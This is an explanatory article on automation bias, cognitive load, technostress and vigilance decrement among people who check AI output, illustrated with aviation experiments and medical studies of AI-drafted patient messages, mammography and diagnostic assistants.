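# Automation bias, technostress and mental overload in people who supervise AI

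## What do automation bias, cognitive load and technostress mean?

Researchers use automation bias, cognitive load and technostress, concepts from psychology and the study of information systems, to explain why people who check the work of AI systems sometimes miss errors. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. Technostress is stress from using technology at work or having to adapt to it. In this field, a supervisor is anyone responsible for checking and correcting an AI system's output or actions, and is very often also the system's user.

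A doctor who uses AI to answer patients' messages supervises the AI. Software drafts a reply inside the patient portal, the website through which patients write to their clinic, and the doctor edits, discards or sends it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes one case from a study of 146,000 portal conversations. A 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft told her that the medication might take some adjustment in diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

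Supervision worked in that case, but it can fail if the doctor cannot keep up. The drafts in the study were often too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only once physicians change less than 30% of the text. The team measured how much editing the drafts needed but has not yet measured the time involved. Supervision can also fail if the doctor stops checking and sends whatever the software produced. The resulting harm depends on the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the drafts from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, posed a risk of severe harm or death.

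*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every AI draft before sending it. That is mildly reassuring, but a doctor can shorten a greeting without correcting wrong advice. Strictly, verification means checking an output against evidence independent of the system that produced it, such as the patient's chart or her answer to a question.

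### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people work with flight computers, in a collaboration with NASA's Ames Research Center. By then these computers also diagnosed malfunctions and recommended decisions, as Mosier, Skitka and colleagues pointed out in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996). *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* repeats a wording that has persisted in the medical literature, in which users accept computer output "as a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and the rule here is roughly that the computer's output is correct.

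In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that follow from automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from the aid without verifying it, or even though other evidence contradicts it. If the doctor had sent the advice about diet, she would have made a commission error. If she had failed to think of pregnancy because nothing in the draft raised it, she would have made an omission error. A single message can contain both. Omissions may be harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that the reader has to recognise what is absent.

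People also miss things when no machine is helping them. Psychologists call the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on the vigilance decrement. Skitka therefore needed a comparison group. Eighty students worked through 100 events in a simple flight simulation, half with a monitoring aid that prompted them and half without. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate. When the aid stayed silent on six events, they missed an average of 2.44, while students without the aid missed 0.18. When it gave wrong directions on six others, they followed an average of 3.92, even though the gauges contradicted the directions.

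Relying on a good tool can be reasonable. In the same experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with about 84% for those without it, so the aid helped on balance even though it produced a new kind of miss. Reliance becomes complacency when a person checks an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. A doctor who only glances at drafts that confirm appointments, having found them almost always right, shows justified trust. If she gives the same glance to drafts about new symptoms, where errors are more common and more harmful, she is probably complacent.

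Complacency concerns how often and how closely a person checks a system, while automation bias concerns what the person bases a decision on. The two overlap in practice, and "over-trust" covers both. It means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. The term describes behaviour, so a person can over-trust a machine without having a high opinion of it. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, yet they followed most of its wrong directions.

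### Cognitive load and its measurement

Cognitive load theory began in the 1980s as an account of how people learn. Knees, Raffel and colleagues apply it to medicine in *Cognitive Load Theory and Its Impact on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The theory's central idea is that working memory, which holds what a person is actively thinking about, has limited capacity. According to the brief, it can hold five to nine pieces of information, of which a person can critically analyse around four, and the contents fade within a minute unless the person makes an effort to keep them.

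The theory divides load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from information that the task itself requires, which for the doctor with the nauseous patient means the symptoms, the drug and the possible causes. Extrinsic load comes from anything that gets in the way, such as three paragraphs of padding in the draft, an alert about somebody else's blood test, or worry about a sick relative. Germane load is the deliberate effort of building and using long-term knowledge, as when the doctor compares this patient with the typical case of reflux. An AI draft can plausibly reduce the doctor's load by sparing her some writing while also adding to it by giving her more to read.

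Overload occurs when demands exceed what a person can meet. An AHRQ brief names too much information, interruptions and multitasking, and chaotic surroundings as the usual causes in hospitals. In its invented example, a hospital doctor switches between duplicate charts and reads incoming messages while a patient is talking. She recognises heart failure, which fits a familiar pattern, but misses the new cough and slightly raised temperature that point to pneumonia as well. According to the brief, people under overload can still think quickly and intuitively, but lack the free working memory they need for slow, analytical thinking. The brief also cites a study in which radiology residents were 12% more likely to make a diagnostic error when they took one more phone call than average, but it acknowledges that surprisingly little research has established that high load causes worse diagnosis.

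Researchers can't observe cognitive load directly, so they mostly ask people to rate it. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the best-known questionnaire, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. The Paas scale is a single nine-point rating of mental effort. Such ratings come after the fact and interrupt the work, as AHRQ notes, but they can be informative. In a study of neonatal intensive care, nurses' NASA-TLX scores were associated with all twelve kinds of missed care examined, while staffing ratios were associated with only seven.

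A second method adds a secondary task. Someone reviewing drafts might also have to press a button whenever a tone sounds, and if the responses slow down, the drafts are presumably taking up more of that person's capacity. A third method measures bodily signals such as pupil size, tiny eye movements, heart rate and the variation between heartbeats, which all change with the difficulty of a task. These two methods track load while it occurs, but neither can separate intrinsic from extrinsic load. Hospitals can also analyze the time-stamped logs of their record systems without disturbing anyone, but the logs show only what people did, so load has to be inferred.

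These measures can give conflicting results. In one pilot of AI-drafted replies that Hu and colleagues review, scores derived from the NASA-TLX fell significantly, but the time clinicians spent reading and writing did not change. Either the drafts made the work easier without making it faster, or the clinicians who answered the survey liked the tool. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Some workload questionnaires also measure parts of stress. The NASA-TLX includes frustration, and the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, another common instrument, counts psychological stress as one of its three components. Part of any correlation between load and stress may therefore come from this overlap in the questionnaires.

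### Technostress

Craig Brod introduced the word technostress in 1984. He described it as "a modern disease of adaptation", a phrase quoted in *From Technostressors to AI-Stressors*, Sapkota, Makkonen and colleagues' review of 66 articles on AI and stress at work. Later researchers dropped the medical language and started from a general definition of stress as a relationship between people and their surroundings that people judge to tax or exceed their resources and endanger their well-being. Because this definition depends on people's own judgement, two doctors with identical inboxes may feel different amounts of stress.

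Organisational researchers then named five standard sources of this stress, called technostress creators. The examples in the table come from the studies that Sapkota and colleagues collected.

| Creator | Meaning | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Technology forces people to work faster and longer | An AI tool brings extra data fields to verify and more cases to sort by urgency |
| Invasion | Work reaches people at any hour | Employees open ChatGPT after work to keep their skills current |
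| Complexity | People feel that their skills fall short | Clinicians receive drug alerts dense with genetic information |
| Insecurity | People fear losing their jobs to the technology or to colleagues who know it better | Radiology trainees expect fewer posts for human diagnosticians |
| Uncertainty | Constant changes and upgrades unsettle people | New releases of generative AI keep resetting what counts as good performance |

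Unreliability, which covers errors, freezes and crashes, was added later. The review is a good guide to the forms technostress takes with AI. It can't show whether AI adds stress on balance, because Sapkota and colleagues left out studies that treated AI only as a way to relieve stress, and most of the evidence they kept comes from one-time surveys.

"Overload" has different meanings in research on technostress and cognitive load. As a technostress creator, it means work pressure that people report, often over weeks or months. In cognitive load theory, it means overloaded working memory during a particular task. Technostress is a stress response, cognitive load is a demand on the mind, and automation bias is a pattern of decisions. They don't always occur together. A bored doctor with an empty inbox can approve a bad draft, a difficult case can take all of a doctor's concentration without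 distressing her, and a doctor who loses sleep over her job prospects may still check every line.

### How users became supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves industrial operators to watch the machine and step in when it fails, while depriving them of the practice they need to take over. For a long time, the people who supervised automation were mostly operators and pilots, who had training and procedures for the role.

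Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has given a similar role to almost anyone with a computer. According to the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), older AI systems typically produced a single output, such as a risk score, and the people overseeing them judged whether it was correct. But a chatbot's essay or program often has no single correct answer to compare it with, and the companies that sell chatbots tell users to check important information themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

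Agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves, add further to the supervisor's job. Someone who has an agent edit files or send messages must follow its plan, keep track of what it has done, foresee side effects, and approve or refuse its requests for permission, while still pursuing their original goal. The requests can come so often that people stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including that supervisors be able to stay alert to automation bias.

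### The assumed causal chain

These ideas could form a causal chain in which more AI means more to check, the extra checking overloads people, overload causes stress, and stressed people check less. Some papers treat parts of this chain as settled. Mitchell and colleagues write that people favour mental shortcuts especially when overloaded, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely.

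Each link still needs its own evidence. AI may lower the load, as clinicians reported in the pilot of drafted replies. Stress may make some people check more, out of fear of blame. People may also stop checking even without overload, because the machine is usually right. Skitka's experiment gives some support to this last possibility. Students with and without the aid rated the task equally difficult and reported equal effort, yet those with the aid missed about thirteen times as many critical events. But results from students in a laboratory may not apply to doctors at the end of a shift, and the experiment doesn't show whether overload would have made matters worse.

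Giving each doctor fewer drafts should help if overload is what stops them checking, but it may change very little if the cause is long experience of a reliable machine. To find out which is the cause, researchers have to vary the workload while keeping the aid's reliability constant, and record how often people check. A survey in which stressed employees report relying heavily on AI cannot settle this, because the reliance may have come before the stress, or a heavy workload may have caused both.

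## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

People may follow wrong advice even when they are not overloaded. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka proposed three explanations for automation bias: people save effort by taking the machine's answer, they defer to the machine as an expert, or they feel less responsible when a machine shares the task. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues worked out what each explanation implies. More than one may apply to the same person, but their predictions differ, so experiments can partly separate them.

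### Effort, authority and responsibility

Psychologists call people cognitive misers because they tend to use a shortcut when one will do. Comparing a drafted reply with the patient's chart takes time and usually confirms the draft. A doctor may therefore accept the draft without opening the chart, even if she doesn't believe the software knows better than she does. If effort is the explanation, she should catch an error in the draft once somebody puts the chart next to it. Another doctor's advice should also tempt her just as much, as Dzindolet and colleagues note, because it saves her the same work. People may also do some of the work but less than they otherwise would. The researchers cite an experiment in which pilots given a poor route by a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots given no suggestion.

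If authority is the explanation, the doctor does open the chart, sees that it contradicts the draft, and concludes that she must be mistaken. We would then expect people to accept wrong advice even when they can see the evidence against it, especially if they doubt their own knowledge. People do seem to have high expectations of machines. Before one experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues told some students that a computer would help them search 200 pictures, and others that a previous participant would. Both groups heard that the help would be imperfect. On average, the first group expected about 14 errors from the computer, and the second expected about 46 from the person.

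People may also accept wrong advice because they feel less responsible for checking it. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) gives the example that people cheer and clap more loudly alone than in a group. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing, and a machine might count as another member of the group. The doctor would then check less, even with a low opinion of the software, if she felt that she wasn't the only safeguard. She would probably check more if she had to answer for the reply or believed that her effort made a difference. In an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, people in groups of nine thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone. The loafing disappeared when the object was a detached doorknob, perhaps because everyone felt needed for the harder task.

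### The flight task of 1999

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a flight simulation in which students did several tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid announced these events in one corner of the screen and recommended a response.

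Students with the aid made far more omission errors than students without it. The researchers counted any button press as noticing, even the wrong button, so an omission error meant that the student had pressed nothing. Commission errors had no control group, because students without the aid received no wrong prompts. Among those with the aid, only one student resisted all six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

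Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true of the six unprompted events but, according to the report to NASA, not of the total score.

The students may have overlooked the gauges, or seen them and not believed them. To find out which, Skitka gave another 200 students three imaginary emergencies. In one, the flight computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing, and the students had to decide which engine to shut down. The other two involved a car with a possible oil problem and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. The students made several choices, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages were 0.01 for the aeroplane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04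 for the reactor.

This is evidence that people accept a machine's wrong advice to save effort, rather than because they defer to its authority. Once students had both readings in front of them, they no longer favoured the machine. But they had nothing else to do, and the question stated how reliable each source was, so the result may not hold for a busy person who has to guess how reliable the machine is. The averages also hid differences between people. In the aeroplane scenario, the most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

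In the scenarios, students also tended to side with whichever source called for action, which none of the three explanations predicts. When one source called for shutting down the reactor and the other for leaving it running, the average was +0.36 if the computer called for the shutdown and −0.38 if the gauges did. In the flight task, the aid wrongly prompted students to act, while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing. Some of the obedience in that task may therefore reflect a readiness to act rather than faith in a computer.

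There is weaker evidence that people accept wrong advice because it lets them shed responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, but so did students who believed that it made them more accurate. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong directions, the fewer errors they made, although a summary sentence in Skitka's report gives the opposite result. These are correlations among 39 people who filled in a questionnaire after the task, and some of their answers may have been attempts to explain to themselves what they had just done.

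Attempts to change responsibility directly had little effect. Skitka ran the task again with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the second person reduced neither kind of error. Social loafing may have cancelled out the benefit of having someone else check. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and made some of them accountable for their performance, again without a significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may well both feel more accountable and take more care, so this doesn't show that an employer can produce the same care by assigning blame.

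Professional training did not prevent commission errors either. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described by Aviation Today, the cockpit display showed a warning of an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. False memories may be one reason pilots don't notice such a lapse. In the accountability experiment, some pilots describing their decisions remembered expected cues that had not been there, and someone with such a memory can sincerely report having checked.

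### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

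The least experienced readers' results are roughly what one would expect if they had adopted about four in five suggestions, whether right or wrong. Experienced readers resisted more often but still got most of the misleading cases wrong. Authority and effort can both explain the difference, since a novice has more reason to defer to an expert system and has to work harder to check it.

Both the radiologists and the students in the imaginary emergencies had the contradicting evidence in front of them the whole time, yet the students showed no general preference for the computer. This is probably because a gauge reading needs almost no interpretation, whereas a mammogram needs a great deal. Placing the evidence next to the output will therefore help people who supervise AI most when the evidence is easy to read. A source document that takes an hour to understand may do little good, even if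 the software displays it prominently.

The experiment cannot show how much harm AI does in a real clinic. The simulated system erred on 30% of the last 40 images, and the readers did not rate the same images unaided, so we don't know how well they would have done without it. A real system can help on balance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The review treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing.

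### Language models that give doctors wrong advice

A language model can give reasons along with a diagnosis, so its user can leave the reasoning to it as well as the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which AI retrieves facts or does paperwork, from cognitive outsourcing, in which it takes over the reasoning. "Cognitive surrender" means much the same as cognitive outsourcing. The review cites evidence that people who rely heavily on AI score lower on critical thinking, particularly trainees. This correlation could also arise because people use AI more if they dislike thinking problems through.

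Experiments that control the advice are more informative. Liu and colleagues describe a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice from an AI raised the chance of a correct decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a chance above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Wrong advice made participants much less accurate than they were with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also includes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had training in AI literacy. Knowing in general that models make mistakes apparently did not protect them, just as it had not protected the students in the flight task.

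People who repeat a machine's mistake might have made the same mistake alone, so counting every match can overstate how often they accept wrong advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it still generated suggestions, but the doctor never saw them.

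When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases with the suggestion on screen and in 38.8% without it. Doctors therefore often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice, probably because the same symptoms misled both. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to the advice, and the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one (estimated odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

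Across all consultations, the assistant seemed to help. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with it and 62.3% without it. However, Cusacovich and colleagues had chosen hard cases, and the unaided doctors could not look anything up. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the paper lists the assistant's manufacturer among its affiliations. A newer model would probably make mistakes on different cases, so the 17-point gap may not apply to it.

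In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), twenty-eight doctors in a Chinese hospital first diagnosed five cases each from the admission records. They answered again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. Less experienced doctors improved significantly after seeing the list, while specialists in blood diseases did not. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse.

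Yu and colleagues' result is weaker than their conclusion that such lists often mislead doctors, because they counted unchanged and worse answers together and defined improvement as giving the correct diagnosis on a later attempt. A doctor who first missed the disease and then received a list that also omitted it had little chance of improving, and could end up in the "unchanged or declined" group without adopting anything false. The odds ratio for being in that group was about 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to almost 5,900, which is far too wide to show how strong the effect is.

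A clinical trial found no sign that doctors were adopting a model's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see one of 111 specialists with or without talking to a chatbot first. The chatbot wrote a report for the specialist with a medical history, likely diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers used a classifier to try to tell from the specialists' own notes which patients had used the chatbot, but it did little better than guessing (its F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, was 0.57). Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also showed no significant differences.

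Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption, which seems too strong. If the chatbot was usually right and the specialists would usually have reached the same diagnosis, the notes would look alike whether the specialists had thought for themselves or copied the report. Copying would show only where the chatbot was wrong, and the analysis did not examine those patients separately. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, so many may have barely used it. However, 72 of the 111 rated the tool useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 singled out its preliminary diagnoses as valuable. The trial does make it less likely that specialists copied many bad reports wholesale, since that should have changed the notes noticeably.

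### Fluent and confident wording

Language models write false statements as smoothly as true ones. Liu and colleagues say that models also express high confidence whether or not they are right, and suspect that this makes people more likely to accept their answers uncritically. This is plausible, because a colleague's hesitant tone signals that an answer needs checking, and a reader who expects the same signal from a model won't get it. Fluent text may also make the model seem more knowledgeable and authoritative.

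Like the studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trials with language models described above don't test the idea directly. They compared advice with no advice, or right advice with wrong advice. A direct test would vary the wording of the same wrong answer, for instance confident for some readers and hesitant for others, and measure how many people accept each version. It would also have to do this with right answers, because hesitant wording might make people reject all answers more often.

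The older experiments show that people accept wrong advice even without smooth prose. People using the flight aid saw brief prompts and the mammography readers saw a suggested rating, yet both groups accepted a great deal of wrong advice. The doctors in Yu and colleagues' study also did about the same after reading the model's long reasoning as after seeing the bare list. That study did not isolate the effect of fluency, though, because the reasoning always came second and added content as well as words. Confident wording may still make people more likely to accept wrong advice, but it is unclear by how much.

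### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that outperform them, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats this and automation bias as opposite forms of misjudged trust. The review covers studies of over-reliance, so it cannot show which error is more common.

Doctors can also make the opposite error and reject correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors would have scored considerably higher if they had received and copied the answers GPT-4 produced alone. Those with access may not have received answers that good, but the trial is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors accept any answer a machine gives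 them.

People may rely too much on a machine when they see its answer before forming their own, and too little when they answer first. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of countryside, each for three quarters of a second, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, students saw a computer's answer first. The estimated probability that they would make an error was 0.27 when the computer was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the pattern was the same whether the computer was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In other experiments, students answered before they saw the computer's answer. They then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would count on ten randomly chosen pictures, and they earned cafeteria coupons for correct answers. Even among students who had learned that the computer did far better, 81% chose their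 own answers. In a similar study, 67% of students chose to ignore an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Saving effort can explain both results. When the machine's verdict comes first, accepting it spares people the work of deciding. Once they have already decided, it spares them nothing, and they rely on their confidence in themselves. Deference to authority explains the results less well, because people who saw the computer as the expert should have bet on it. The comparison is only indirect, as Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge. Judging a picture is different from choosing whether to be paid for your own work or the computer's, and some students said a reward should depend on their own performance. That concern about fairness has no obvious equivalent for a doctor editing a draft.

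Trust may also depend on people's experience of a machine's mistakes. Romeo and Conti write that failures, especially the first, can erode trust considerably. But in two experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, most people running a simulated orange juice plant stayed with the type of control they preferred, manual or automatic, even after a failure. The stakes might matter too. Dzindolet and colleagues mention Gulf War soldiers who turned off their automated systems, and suggest that under-use of automation may be the greater problem in combat.

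People may also follow algorithmic advice selectively, when it matches stereotypes about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They found some evidence of it, though not among the civil servants they tested, and no evidence that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, has a similar effect. Romeo and Conti explain that it can make people rely too much on a model whose output matches their views and too little on one whose output would correct them. A supervisor who rejects a fair share of outputs may therefore seem suitably sceptical while still approving the errors she would have made herself.

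### How often the machine has to be right

Whether advice helps on balance depends on how often it is right. Suppose a doctor decides correctly in 80% of cases alone, 95% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Right advice raises her accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30, so the advice helps only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

We can also compare a doctor working with the machine to the machine working alone. In the table, we assume that anyone who follows the machine blindly is correct exactly as often as the machine is.

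| Advice is right | Doctor alone | Machine alone | Doctor with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 77.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 95% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 80% | 99% | 94.6% |

The doctor and the machine together are more accurate than either alone only if the machine is right between about 67% and 91% of the time. Above that range, the doctor still corrects half of the machine's errors, but she loses more accuracy than she gains because she also overrules 5% of its right answers. Over-trust and algorithm aversion can therefore both lower the same person's accuracy. In reality she would probably reject fewer right answers as the machine improved, so the upper limit depends heavily on the assumption that the 5% stays fixed.

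In Skitka's flight task, students with the aid responded correctly to 94% of the 88 events with a correct prompt, compared with 82% for students without it. On the other 12 events, the aided students got 47% right and the unaided students almost 99%. At these rates, total scores would have been the same with or without the aid if it had been right on about 80% of events. It was right on 88%, so it raised the total score. The comparison slightly understates the aid's benefit, because the unaided students apparently received full marks on the six false prompts for doing nothing.

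Such a calculation requires accuracy without advice, with right advice and with wrong advice, and most of the medical studies do not provide all three. The mammography experiment lacks accuracy without advice. The calculation also counts all errors equally. A doctor could score higher with the machine and still do more harm if her own errors would only have delayed a few harmless prescriptions, while the errors she accepts from the machine include missed cancers.

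The doctor's 50% accuracy in cases with wrong advice can also change. If a long run of right answers from the machine led her to check less, and that accuracy fell to 20%, the machine would have to be right in 80% of cases, instead of 67%, before it helped her.

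## Why is it hard to watch a machine that is usually right?

People can get worse at checking a machine even if they never decide to trust it more. Systematic research on this began during the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch their screens for signals that rarely came. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated the job with a clock test, in which people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial and reported the occasional step of double length. They missed more of these double steps as the session went on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In later studies it typically began after 20 to 30 minutes, and sometimes after only five.

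Intensive training does not let people sustain high performance indefinitely, even in elite military units. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on armoured vehicle crews, describes people as poorly suited to watching for infrequent signals, especially when they have slept badly.

A doctor who reviews drafted replies has an easier job in some ways than someone watching the dial in the clock test. The drafts vary, so they are less monotonous, and each one waits until she opens it. But a wrong sentence about a drug can look just like a right one, whereas a double step on the dial looks different from a single one. The clock test gives some reason to suspect that she will catch fewer errors late in a long session than at the start, though we can't use it to predict how fast her attention will fade.

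### Boredom and effort

Psychologists traditionally saw watching as undemanding work and blamed the decrement on underload. On this view, too little stimulation lowers arousal, the body's general state of alertness, and people start to miss things. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews describe this explanation and argue against it in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). Some evidence supports it, since Mackworth found that amphetamine, a stimulant, reduced the decrement. However, heart rate and skin conductance, two classic measures of arousal, do not reliably correlate with performance.

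The rival explanation is overload, meaning that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them and eventually leaves too little for the task. Grier et al. (2003) favour this account and point out that people rate such tasks as demanding and stressful. Warm and colleagues add that people finish them less engaged and more distressed, and that both changes grow with the difficulty of the task. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that the theory refers to specific resources for controlling one's own thinking, not to willpower in general.

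The evidence that watching takes effort is stronger than the evidence that depleted resources cause the misses. A dull task can be tiring because people have to keep dragging their attention back to it. High ratings of effort would then be compatible with either under-stimulation or depleted resources as the cause of the misses, and some researchers have looked for a compromise between the two explanations. The cause matters in practice because an extra task might help a supervisor who is under-stimulated but would probably make one whose resources have run low perform worse.

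This kind of overload comes from having to pay attention continuously, so it can affect a person who has very few decisions to make. A manager who looks only at the number of drafts in a doctor's queue would miss it.

### The complacency experiment of 1993

Complacency, unlike the vigilance decrement, should depend on how the machine has behaved. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed.

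Each person completed four 30-minute sessions. For some, the routine detected the same percentage of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one.

Tiredness alone can't explain this, because both groups had worked for the same length of time. A changing routine presumably reminded people that it could fail, while a consistent one gave them no reason to check again. The consistent routine was sometimes a poor one, so the result concerns consistency more than quality. A mediocre AI system that makes mistakes at a steady rate might therefore make its supervisor less watchful too.

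In a further experiment, monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so complacency seems to have required other work competing for attention. In vigilance research, however, people do badly when watching is their only task. The difference may be that failures in the simulation were more frequent or easier to see than double steps on a dial.

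Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people noticed, not how often they checked the system. Somebody who sensibly checks a reliable system once a minute will miss a fault that appears and disappears between checks. To show complacency in the strict sense, researchers would have to compare how often people checked with how often they should have.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. On this account, a doctor who glances at a draft and one who reads it without opening the chart both fail to attend to the evidence that would expose an error.

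### When errors are rare

Rare errors create another difficulty, because most of a supervisor's objections can be wrong even if her attention never fades. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 replies and 1% of them contain a serious mistake. The supervisor catches 80% of the bad drafts and wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones. On average, she catches 8 of the 10 bad drafts and objects to 49.5 of the 990 good ones, so only 8 of her 57.5 objections, about 14%, are justified.

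More generally, if a share *p* of the drafts is wrong, the share of her objections that are justified is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). The table shows how this share falls as the system improves, even though her skill is the same in every row.

| Drafts that are wrong | Justified objections per 1,000 drafts | Needless objections per 1,000 drafts | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
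| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

The reviewer would look worse than someone who approved everything if her employer counted only correct judgements. With 1% of drafts wrong, she judges about 949 of 1,000 correctly, while approving them all would get 990 right. Her work is still worthwhile if a mistake that reaches a patient does more than about six times as much harm as a needless objection. Missing a pregnancy surely does that much harm, though a clumsy greeting probably does not.

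She may learn from experience to stop objecting. When she objects needlessly, she soon finds out, because she checks and finds nothing wrong, but she may not hear of an error she missed until months later, if ever. Suppose she becomes more reluctant, and objects to only 1% of good drafts but catches only half of the bad ones. About a third of her objections are now justified, which will feel like better judgement, even though five bad drafts reach patients instead of two.

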